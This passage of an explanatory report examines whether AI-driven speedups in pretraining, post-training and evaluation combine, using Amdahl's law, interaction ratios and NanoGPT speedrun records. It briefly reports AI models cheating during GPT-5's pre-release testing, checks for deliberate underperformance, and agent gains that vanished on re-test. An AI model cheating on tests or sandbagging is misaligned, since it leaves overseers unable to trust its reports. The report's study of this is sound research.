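# Do AI-driven speedups in pretraining, post-training and evaluation combine?

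## What does it mean for speedups in AI research to combine?

AI companies now use AI systems to help build new ones by writing code, running experiments and looking for cheaper ways to train a model. Researchers have measured large speedups in several parts of this work. Composability is the degree to which speedups in separate parts combine to speed up the whole.

In April 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests the capabilities and dangers of AI systems, published a study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own) had by then earned a share of the credit for four records. Because the contest covers only pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, METR cautioned that pretraining is "one piece of the AI R&D stack" and that how acceleration there "composes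 with other parts is an open question". It added that tests such as PostTrainBench, in which agents carry out the later stage of training, could help cover other pieces. But even a test for every piece would leave the question open if each one measured a speedup while the rest of the work stayed the same.

### How a model is made

Work on a model starts with data. Researchers gather a very large amount of text and filter out the poor parts, and for later training they prepare worked examples and practice tasks. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) present economic models of AI that helps to improve AI. They expect better filtering to give a one-time boost. They think data for the later stages may be easier to keep supplying, and that AI systems could help design the practice tasks.

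In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in this corpus. Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the other methods of building AI mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. Researchers usually measure progress by pretraining loss, which is how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. They try to lower it by changing the model's architecture, by improving the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the model's internal numbers during training) and by writing faster kernels, the low-level routines that run on the chips. Agents have contributed to this kind of work, as the speedrun records show. Most of the computing power goes into experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

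Pretraining produces a base model, which predicts text well but makes a poor assistant. Post-training makes it useful through fine-tuning on chosen examples and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. Pretraining loss doesn't measure how well a model does any of these things.

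Agents have also done research close to this stage. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its Claude models, describes a project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

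Evaluation measures what a model can do and how it behaves, and it happens throughout development. Researchers score trial models to decide which changes to keep, then test the finished model for abilities and risks before release. AI helps with this too. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes pre-release testing of OpenAI's GPT-5, in which an AI review of the model's written reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR's confidence also rested partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions, which was a slower process.

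Every stage depends on software that moves data, schedules jobs on thousands of chips and restarts them when they fail. Agents have taken over more of the work here than anywhere else. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code being added to the company's codebase. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the fault to a single debugging flag in about two hours, which Anthropic says would normally take two to three days. The company thinks Claude lags its staff much more in judging which goals to pursue and which results to trust, and every stage needs some of that judgement.

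### Four meanings of "speedup"

A speedup is the old time or cost of getting a result divided by the new time or cost. People use the word for four quantities that can change independently.

The most familiar kind of speedup is faster work on a task. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the newest Claude model as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower. Even an accurate figure can mislead, because people change what they do when some tasks take less time. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing code changes. Each document and each code change takes an hour. If AI doubles the speed of coding, the same four documents and four code changes take six hours, a gain of 33 per cent. If the engineer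 still spends half the day on each, they produce four documents and eight code changes, which would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50 per cent. Under simple assumptions, the gain in value lies between these two figures. In a variant where each code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, the range is 67 to 200 per cent.

That range matters for the more spectacular reports. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes to Anthropic's systems that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not otherwise have been done, so the four-year estimate is a poor guide to how much sooner the next model will arrive. For this reason, METR (2026) asked about value separately from speed in its survey of technical workers. It considers value closer to what matters but harder for people to estimate.

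Researchers also speak of a speedup when they need less compute for the same result. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so halving the compute doubles the efficiency. Here too, the size of the speedup depends on whether one measures time or cost. METR's April study cites two estimates of the progress since 2019 in training a model to the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI system. One estimates that training time on the same hardware fell by a factor of 707, and the other that cost fell by a factor of about 75.

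Small tests can produce large speedups. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x by April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. These figures are quite good for comparing models with one another and with people, but Anthropic warns against treating them as speedups of real training, since they depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code was.

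A third quantity is the calendar time to the next model. A company can shorten it without technical progress by releasing smaller improvements more often.

For capability growth, the speedup is instead a ratio of two rates of progress. A common scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmark scores. Epoch AI found that from April 2024 the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, so capability growth can speed up for reasons other than AI doing the research.

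An invented example shows how far the four can diverge. A laboratory releases a model every twelve months, after nine months of research and a three-month final training run. Each model has eight times the effective compute of the last, where effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. That is three doublings, and each doubling adds the same amount of capability, which is roughly how the ECI has behaved. An agent then finds a change that, on top of the usual improvements, halves the compute needed for the final run. The laboratory can finish the planned model six weeks early, or keep the three-month run and get a model four doublings ahead of the last one instead of three.

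| Speedup in | If the laboratory finishes early | If it trains a stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' tasks | 1 | 1 |
| Compute for the same result | 2 | 2 |
| Calendar time to the next model | 1.14 | 1 |
| Growth in capability | 1.14 | 1.33 |

The extra growth from the stronger model lasts for one round. Unless the agent finds something similar the following year, the laboratory goes back to three doublings.

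Estimates for a real company vary in the same way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities there advanced about twice as fast over the past year as in the year before. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much labour must have increased to produce that doubling. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both labour and experiment compute, the computing power used for trial runs. If the two count equally and only labour speeds up, labour must rise by the square of the gain, or four to nine times. Researchers also find the easy ideas first, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra therefore estimates an increase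 of about tenfold, though the figure is very uncertain.

So the same acceleration can be described as 2, 3 or 10. The range of four to nine depends heavily on the equal weighting. If labour counted for a third instead of a half, the range would be eight to 27.

### Three senses of "combine"

Suppose agents have sped up two parts of AI research, and both measurements are sound. Asking whether the gains combine could still mean asking any of three questions.

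The technical question is whether two improvements work together in the same model. The interaction ratio measures this. It is the speedup from both improvements together, divided by the product of their separate speedups, so a ratio of 1 means that they multiply. The ratio is below 1 when both improvements remove the same waste. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels that run at 50 per cent of the chips' capacity, which can become at most twice as fast. If two changes each make such kernels 1.5 times faster on their own, multiplying gives 2.25, but the combined speedup can be at most 2, so the ratio is at most 0.89. The same question arises between stages, since a pretraining recipe that uses less compute helps less if the base model it produces responds badly to post-training.

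Two improvements may work perfectly together and still not bring the release date forward, if the project is waiting for something else. Anthropic has already had this problem. As Claude produced more code, human review became a bottleneck, a step that limits overall speed however fast the other steps become. The company also reports having far more ideas for new projects and tools than it has the capacity to pursue.

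The remaining question is whether a better model speeds up the next round of research. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a feedback loop whose strength is the product of two elasticities, which measure how much capability rises with better algorithms and how much the rate of discovery rises with capability. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. Earlier discoveries also affect later ones directly, usually by making them harder to find. If the total effect, including this direct one, exceeds 1, progress accelerates even with no growth in staff or compute.

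On the authors' rough calibration of September 2026, that would require each additional ECI point to raise research productivity by 15 per cent. They estimated the figure at about 9 per cent by spreading the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between two Claude models. They think the fourfold gain is an overestimate, but also expect the return per point to be rising. In a note for METR, two of them call the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the model.

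The loop can also start strong and then fade. When AI improves only one component of training, Cunningham and colleagues expect a "growth spurt" that stalls once the neglected components make up most of the cost. Not every gain in capability feeds back into research, either. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Those skills help with optimising code, but it is less obvious that they help anyone choose which experiments to run.

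Forecasters care whether speedups combine because they often have a speedup for one stage and want to predict a date for overall progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) point out in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. If that gain carries through post-training, release schedules and the next round of research, it supports the economic models cited in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. If the gain stops at any of those points, a forecast based on it will predict much faster progress than actually occurs.

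## How does a speedup in one part change the speed of the whole?

Speeding up a stage can save at most the time that stage used to take. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, applied this reasoning to computers in 1967, and engineers call the resulting formula Amdahl's law. When stages run one after another, each stage's new time is its share of the original total time divided by its speedup. The overall speedup is 1 divided by the sum of these new times. Anthropic has since applied the law to its own research.

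In a hypothetical 100-day project, pretraining takes 40 days, post-training 40 and evaluation 20. If AI makes pretraining ten times as fast, that stage takes 4 days and the project takes 64. The overall speedup is 1 / (0.4/10 + 0.4 + 0.2), or 1.56. Even instant pretraining would leave 60 days of other work, so speeding up pretraining alone can't make the project more than 1.67 times as fast.

If AI also makes post-training ten times as fast, that saves another 36 days. Evaluation still takes 20 days, but it now makes up 71 per cent of the project instead of 20 per cent. The whole project speeds up tenfold only if evaluation also becomes ten times as fast.

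| Stages made ten times as fast | Length of project | Speedup of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 days | 1 |
| Pretraining | 64 days | 1.56 |
| Pretraining and post-training | 28 days | 3.57 |
| All three | 10 days | 10 |

Faster pretraining or faster post-training alone speeds up the whole project by a factor of 1.56. Multiplying the two speedups gives 2.44, but together the improvements give 3.57, so the interaction ratio is 1.46. The ratio is above 1 because each improvement saves 36 days, and the second saves them from a project that the first has already cut from 100 days to 64. For any two stages in sequence, if the improvements save fractions a and b of the original time, the ratio is 1 + ab/(1 − a − b), which is always above 1.

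The ratio is above 1 in this case because each improvement achieves so little alone. Together, the two tenfold speedups still make the whole project only 3.57 times faster. The ratio also depends on which speedups are used to calculate it. Multiplying the speedups of the two stages gives an expected speedup of 100, and so a ratio of 0.04. A benchmark for pretraining alone would measure the tenfold speedup of that stage, not the 1.56-fold speedup of the whole project, so a forecaster who uses it also needs to know how much of the project pretraining takes up.

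The formula assumes that each stage starts only after the previous one ends, and that the stages don't compete for the same chips or people. If researchers prepare post-training tasks while pretraining runs, for example, faster preparation may save no calendar time.

### A faster kernel for Gemini

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) contains a real example. AlphaEvolve is a coding agent that uses the company's Gemini models to propose programs, runs and scores them automatically, and builds on the most promising ones. It found a better way to split a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces, which made an important kernel in Gemini's architecture 23 per cent faster and reduced Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

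The two figures give a rough estimate of the kernel's share of training time. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19 per cent less time, so if that saved 1 per cent of training time, the kernel originally took about 5 per cent of it. In VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, a DeepMind researcher describes the 23 per cent as an improvement in running time. If that means running time fell by 23 per cent, the share was nearer 4 per cent. Either way, cutting the kernel's running time to zero would have made training only about 1.05 times as fast.

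AlphaEvolve also cut the engineering work on such kernels from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. One could therefore describe the same project as a speedup of several times for the engineers, 1.23 times for the kernel or 1.01 times for training. Even the 1.01 times speedup saves a lot of money because training runs are so expensive.

The same agent wrote a scheduling rule for Google's data centres. The rule keeps an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources from sitting idle. This gain should multiply with the faster kernel, since the scheduler frees up more machines and the kernel gets more training out of each one. If training receives its share of the recovered capacity, the two gains together make it about 1.7 per cent faster.

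### Gains that multiply and gains that overlap

The speedups from two improvements multiply when each improvement cuts the time by the same proportion whether or not the other is in use. For instance, the length of a training run is roughly the number of steps times the time per step. An optimiser that needs half as many steps gives a speedup of 2, and a kernel that makes each step 1.5 times as fast gives a speedup of 1.5. Together they give a speedup of 3, so the interaction ratio is 1.

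The combined speedup is harder to predict when gains may overlap. Suppose two filters each remove a quarter of the training text, the model would have learned nothing from that text, and training compute is proportional to the amount of text. Either filter alone gives a speedup of 1.33. Their combined speedup depends on how much of the same text they both remove.

| Text that the two filters remove | Text left | Combined speedup | Interaction ratio |
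|---|---|---|---|
| The same quarter | 75% | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| Quarters that overlap by chance | 56% | 1.78 | 1 |
| Two separate quarters | 50% | 2 | 1.13 |

The separate results are identical in all three rows, so the only way to tell which row applies is to train a model with both filters and measure the result.

### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues use similar arithmetic to ask what happens when AI keeps improving only one part of training. In their model, overall algorithmic efficiency, A, depends on two sub-algorithms with efficiencies A₁ and A₂. AI improves A₂ but does nothing for A₁. If training needs both processes and their compute costs add, then

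1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If A₁ and A₂ both start at 1, A starts at 0.5. A tenfold gain in A₂ raises A to 0.91, 1.82 times its starting value. No gain in A₂ can more than double A, because the other process is still as slow as before.

So far this is Amdahl's law with compute in place of time. In the paper's feedback loop, a higher A then helps AI improve A₂ faster. At the start, a 1 per cent gain in A₂ raises A by 0.5 per cent, but after the tenfold gain it raises A by only 0.09 per cent. Further work on A₂ then barely improves the model that must find the next improvement, so the loop weakens and the rapid growth stalls.

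Even a strong loop can stall early. For the growth of A to keep accelerating, three effects must add up to more than 1:

- the direct effect of past gains in A₂ on the search for new ones
- the effect that runs through the model's capability, which is proportional to the elasticity of A with respect to A₂
- the change in that elasticity as A₂ grows, which is negative

Suppose the direct effect is 0.5 and the effect through capability is 4 times the elasticity. At the start, the sum is 0.5 + 2 − 0.5 = 2, well above the threshold of 1. When A₂ reaches 2.33, the elasticity has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3 and the sum is 0.5 + 1.2 − 0.7 = 1, so the acceleration ends. A is then only 40 per cent higher than at the start.

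Progress on the neglected process would change this. A tenfold gain in A₁ raises A by a factor of 1.82 on its own, but by a factor of 5.5 if it follows a tenfold gain in A₂. A long stall could therefore end abruptly if AI became good at the part it had been unable to improve.

Progress can also stall when a part has little room to get faster, as with the kernel that can at most double in speed. If such a kernel also takes only 5 per cent of training time, as Gemini's seems to have done, doubling its speed cuts training time by 2.5 per cent. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still have much room to improve.

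Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as in inference (running a finished model) and elicitation (getting the best performance out of it). New architectures take far more resources to check. AlphaEvolve fits this expectation, since it works only where a program can score each attempt. If the parts that are easiest to check also have little room for improvement, early speedups will predict later ones poorly. Cunningham and colleagues want data on which types of algorithm AI improves most, which would help settle the matter.

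They don't treat a stall as the likely outcome, though. In a note for METR, two of them list several reasons an acceleration might stall, including skills limited to particular algorithms. They do not find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI could also speed up the whole of AI research without getting much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, the ability to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which affects the wider economy. In their model, only narrow capability feeds back into research, so algorithmic efficiency can accelerate while broad capability does not.

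Broad capability also accelerates only if it keeps responding to better algorithms. Suppose the feedback in research has a total strength of 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1. If the response of broad capability weakens by 0.3 per cent for every 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency, the total for broad capability is 0.9, which is too low for it to accelerate. The authors suggest that a shortage of data could cause this. Ordinary scaling might be enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms, which is a well-defined task, but other practical skills might need data that companies don't have.

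Narrow skill might also produce only narrow improvements in algorithms. Agents would then keep raising benchmark scores without finding, for example, a way for models to learn efficiently in new environments. The paper does not yet model this combination of narrow skill and narrow improvements, which might not last. An agent trying only to do well on a benchmark could come across such a learning method, and progress would then quickly become broad.

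The paper describes its clean division as a strong simplification. The tasks that are easy to check include a lot of mathematics and programming, which are valuable in their own right. Still, the distinction affects what we can predict from a measured speedup. A faster way to optimise kernels may lead sooner to the next faster kernel but do very little for a model's work in a hospital, for example.

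### When the shares change

The weakest assumption in Amdahl's law is that the amount of each kind of work stays fixed. John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people who get a faster computer usually give it a bigger problem. Similarly, a laboratory with faster pretraining can do more of it, or move staff to whatever is now holding up the project.

Kwa (2026), in an analysis that some colleagues at METR dispute, uses a formula that allows for this. It depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. Kwa applies it to coding and everything else a researcher does, but it extends to any number of activities. If an activity takes a share s of the time and becomes g times as fast, and people always divide their time in the best way, then

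speedup of the whole = [sum of s × g^(σ − 1)]^(1/(σ − 1))

At σ = 0 no kind of work can replace another, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, it becomes a product in which each speedup has its share of the time as an exponent. Above 1, people move towards the work that has become faster. For the 100-day project, with its shares of 40, 40 and 20 per cent, the formula gives these results:

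| σ | Pretraining 10x faster | Share of time then spent on pretraining | Pretraining and post-training 10x faster | Interaction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.56 | 6% | 3.57 | 1.46 |
| 0.25 | 1.70 | 11% | 4.18 | 1.44 |
| 0.5 | 1.89 | 17% | 4.87 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 2.51 | 40% | 6.31 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.60 | 87% | 8.20 | 0.39 |

As substitution gets easier, every speedup in the table rises and the interaction ratio falls, so a high ratio doesn't indicate fast progress. If pretraining and post-training took no time, evaluation would limit the overall speedup to 5x at σ = 0 and 25x at σ = 0.5. There would be no limit when σ is 1 or more.

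Kwa tries to estimate σ from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years to 2024. Kwa assumes that coding used to take half their time. If σ were 0, they would have had no use for more than twice as much code, because even with instant coding they could only have doubled the rest of their work. The eightfold rise therefore rules out σ = 0, provided the extra code was worth writing. If σ were 0.5, the same rise would require coding to be 23 times as fast and take up 17 per cent of contributors' time. Kwa thinks the true speedup is smaller and the share of time larger, so σ is probably at least 0.5. For values of σ from 0.5 to 2, the formula implies that researchers produce 2.75 to 2.91 times as much as before. Kwa's central estimate is lower, about 2.5, partly because AI probably helps less with high-stakes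 code.

Evidence from ordinary software development suggests a lower σ. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, was associated with 17.3 times as many lines of code, but only 2.8 times as many commits (saved bundles of changes), 1.5 times as many projects per developer and 1.3 times as many software releases. This pattern fits a σ of 0.25 between the output of one step and the human effort in the next.

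These results weaken Kwa's argument. If 17 times as much code can come with 1.3 times as many releases, an eightfold rise in code could come with quite a small gain in finished research. Kwa acknowledges this problem, noting that developers with AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task in an early METR trial. That figure is very uncertain, but correcting for it would lower the estimate for Anthropic's researchers to about 2. Kwa adds that people may also write code that is barely useful, or write it because they enjoy it. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

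However, the GitHub study is observational, most software projects are unlike AI research, and a count of releases misses improvements in quality. Kwa's estimate covers the different kinds of work in a researcher's day, while the estimate by Demirer and colleagues covers successive steps in producing software. Neither applies directly to substitution between pretraining, post-training and evaluation.

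Automating one task can also improve the remaining work by freeing time for it. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, model a job whose output is the product of the quality of each task. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends more time on the others, which changes the value of automating them. For example, a researcher who no longer writes code can think longer about which experiments to run. A calculation using Amdahl's law includes the hours saved on coding but not the benefit of better experiments.

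A laboratory can also try to automate the slow step itself. After human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic, the company introduced an automated reviewer that reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, given that skilled engineers had written the code, but people or other tools would still have to catch the other two thirds.

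Forecasts of very fast progress depend heavily on how far such adjustments can go. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* describes AI systems taking over AI research. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman objects that AI research consists of many activities. He imagines 200 activities, with AI far outperforming people in most of them but helping little with ten. If those ten make up at least 1 per cent of the work, progress can be at most 100 times as fast. Newman grants that an AI with superhuman judgement about which experiments to run could partly make up for slow execution. One of the scenario's authors replied in the comments that their analysis already allowed for such bottlenecks, though they were very uncertain. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman accepted that he had misunderstood parts of the model but still found the highest speedups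 hard to believe.

Newman's limit of 100 depends on σ being 0. At σ = 0.5, the same 1 per cent of the work would limit progress to 10,000 times its original speed. That figure is unreliable because it applies one value of σ to speedups far beyond any that Kwa or Demirer and colleagues studied. Substitution could well become harder as laboratories use up the easy replacements, which would lower σ towards 0.

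## Do improvements to pretraining add up, and do they hold at larger scale?

The NanoGPT speedrun is the longest public record of people adding one pretraining improvement to another. Contestants train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss on a fixed sample of web text falls to 3.28. They may change the architecture, the optimiser, the kernels and most of the rest of the training code, and the shortest training time wins. The contest began with the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

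Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speedup. METR used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help classify every record by where its idea came from.

| Origin of the idea | Total speedup | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or library | 6.7x | A faster library for attention, the mechanism that relates words to one another |
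| Adapted from existing work | 3.0x | Connections that skip layers, borrowed from U-Net, an earlier network design |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6x | The Muon optimiser |

The three figures multiply to the total, apart from rounding. Inventions account for little of the total, partly because the first 20 records mostly updated old code to match published research. Muon was the only invention among those 20, whereas a third of the records since January 2025 have been inventions. METR also graded the ideas by depth and found that shallow and moderate ideas produced about 21x of the 31x, leaving a further factor of about 1.5 for deep ideas and breakthroughs. One contributor gained 30 per cent mainly by switching to a newly released library.

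The four records that AI agents share with people were small improvements. *Aster* (2026), which describes one of the agents, puts three of the gains at 0.9, 1.3 and 1.6 per cent, for a total of just under 4 per cent. All three came largely from low-level engineering such as faster kernels. The fourth agent, Station, changed the training schedule and discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings for months. METR rated all four ideas shallow to moderate, but recent human records looked much the same. METR also didn't know how many attempts had failed or how closely people had directed the agents.

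The contest has continued since March and had reached 82 records by the end of April. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports that the company's automated research system cut the time from 79.7 seconds to 77.5 in June 2026. This 2.8 per cent gain is larger than any of the three above and brings the total speedup to about 35x.

### Why the records don't settle the question

The 31x speedup is not evidence that the improvements are independent. The 77 individual speedups would multiply to 31x however the improvements interacted, because each one is measured against the previous record's time.

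Suppose change A cuts a run from 100 seconds to 80, and change B then cuts it to 60. The two records show speedups of 1.25 and 1.33, which multiply to 1.67. Calculating the interaction ratio also requires knowing B's speedup without A.

| Time with B alone | B's separate speedup | Interaction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 1.67 | 0.8 |
| 75 seconds | 1.33 | 1 |
| 90 seconds | 1.11 | 1.2 |

In the top row, A contributes nothing once B is in place, yet it still holds a record.

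The list of records is also a biased sample, because it includes only improvements that worked with the code at the time. A change that duplicates an earlier one doesn't make training faster, so nobody submits it. Some entries bundle several changes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough savings for 16 changes, and a single submission contributed to three of them. Finding out how the changes interact would require removing some of them or adding them in a different order.

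### Removing changes one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced modern features of a small Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, with older ones. They did this one feature at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. For four features, the separate gains multiplied to 3.55x, but when the researchers reverted all four at once, the model needed only 1.33x as much compute. A longer comparison, going back to the LSTM, a type of network that preceded the Transformer, gave a predicted gain of 21.7x and a measured gain of 7.9x.

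This looks like evidence that the improvements overlap. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes the 3.55x as the product of the gains that the additions make separately. But the researchers removed features from a modern recipe, and removing features reverses the effect of an interaction. Take two changes that together double a model's efficiency:

| How the changes interact | Product of gains when each is added alone to the old recipe | Product of gains when each is removed alone from the new recipe |
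|---|---|---|
| Each works only with the other | 1 | 4 |
| They are independent | 2 | 2 |
| Both do the same job | 4 | 1 |

Gundlach and colleagues found that predictions based on removing features overstate the gain, which matches the top row. Their explanation also fits this reading. They compare the old features to a Model T engine, which might run far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. The modern features seem to depend on one another, so adding any one of them to the old recipe might have achieved little.

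Four changes combine less predictably than two, and the size of the effect is uncertain. The 1.33x comes from curves fitted across several model sizes, while individual training runs gave 2.7x, much closer to the predicted 3.55x.

Gains from better data and better model recipes may overlap more. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Patel and Han trained small models with every combination of seven recipes and seven collections of text from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The gains looked mostly independent, since adding one effect for the recipe and another for the data explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores.

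Their compute figures suggest a larger interaction. New recipes alone improved efficiency by 1.24x a year and new data alone by 1.51x. Multiplying these gives 1.87x a year, but the two together improved efficiency by only 1.57x. Over six years, the joint gain is about 15x, while multiplying the separate gains predicts about 43x. The interaction ratio is therefore about 0.35, if both separate gains start from the 2019 recipe and data.

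Both results can be right, because the 88 per cent describes all 49 combinations, while the joint gain depends on only two, the oldest pair and the newest. The grid also has only one trained model per combination, so noise could account for part of the gap. Still, a forecaster who read "mostly independent" and multiplied the separate gains would overestimate the total almost threefold.

The company Prime Intellect found interactions between components within the speedrun itself. It used a separate track that fixes the model and data and counts training steps instead of seconds, so contestants compete mainly on the optimiser and its settings. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 runs and beat the human record of 2,990 steps, reaching 2,930. About 20 of those 60 steps came from a round of pruning, in which Claude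 removed components one at a time and found that some made the result worse. Left to themselves, the agents kept adding components and rarely tried removing any.

Some newer models do this without prompting. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, covers 153 runs by 18 models without internet access. The agents tried to reduce the number of training steps from 3,290. The best human result was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 in nearly nine days, closing 82 per cent of the gap. The strongest models repeatedly checked whether earlier changes still helped. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record after a new form of normalisation made them useless. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together.

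A single optimiser recipe can contain some changes that make each other redundant and others that help only in combination. An agent that tests each idea once, against one recipe, will discard some useful ideas and keep others after they have stopped helping.

### What agents add to a well-tuned recipe

Judging an agent's contribution also requires knowing its cost. In July 2026, METR proposed measuring an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which it improves a result by as much as people would with the same money. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. This measure is based on the assumption that agents run out of ideas faster than people do.

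METR first estimated the cost of human labour. Two prolific contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8 per cent, or about 14 hours for each 1 per cent. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind each submission, then scaled those estimates up to match the contributors' recollections, which gave about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500 per 1 per cent. One would expect ideas to get harder to find, but the cost stayed about the same as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, so new changes evidently still saved time after earlier ones had made the code much faster.

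METR then started six models from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. Each model had 32 H100s and could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including chip costs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR re-tested the code, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5 per cent, followed by GPT-5.5, with a gain of about 1 per cent and a horizon of $2,300.

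These gains are also smaller than the sum of the savings estimated for each change, which is about 2 per cent for Opus 4.8 and more than 1.6 per cent for GPT-5.5. METR attributes overstated progress to statistical noise, though overlap between the changes could explain some of the difference.

The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70 per cent of the two models' ideas good enough to merge into the official code, but they accounted for only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer rejected brittle tricks such as freezing part of the network once the loss was within 0.001 of the target. But GPT-5.5 rebuilt the software that feeds text to the chips, an idea the maintainer called the "coolest one" of the batch.

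The horizons depend heavily on how much people would need to spend for each 1 per cent. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $14,400 if they needed $10,000, and $120 if they needed $1,000. METR also thinks its set-up was inefficient, because experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. But a cheaper set-up would probably not have raised the largest speedup the agents found.

Running the agent twice may not double the gain, and METR's "apple-picking" model explains why. If an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, a second run searches for improvements that the first has already found. The gains from the two runs then overlap almost completely, even if each run looks productive on its own.

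Noise makes it harder to stack improvements. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined the logs of eight speedrun attempts by agents. Later experiments built on 91 per cent of the results that the agents read as improvements, but only 16 per cent of those results truly beat the previous best. Without careful re-testing, which takes a lot of compute, an agent can spend days combining changes that do nothing.

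Agents have improved quickly at this work. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), agents started from the code for one record and tried to reproduce the next, sometimes with detailed hints. Across 19 such tasks, the best agents recovered less than half of the human speedup. Fable 5 reached 82 per cent a year later without hints, but on a different track, so the results aren't directly comparable. The models may also have learned some of the methods in training. When METR started agents from a record set in 2024, Claude Opus 4.7 openly applied methods from later records from memory, and even Fable 5's winning methods resembled published ones.

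### From a small model to a slightly larger one

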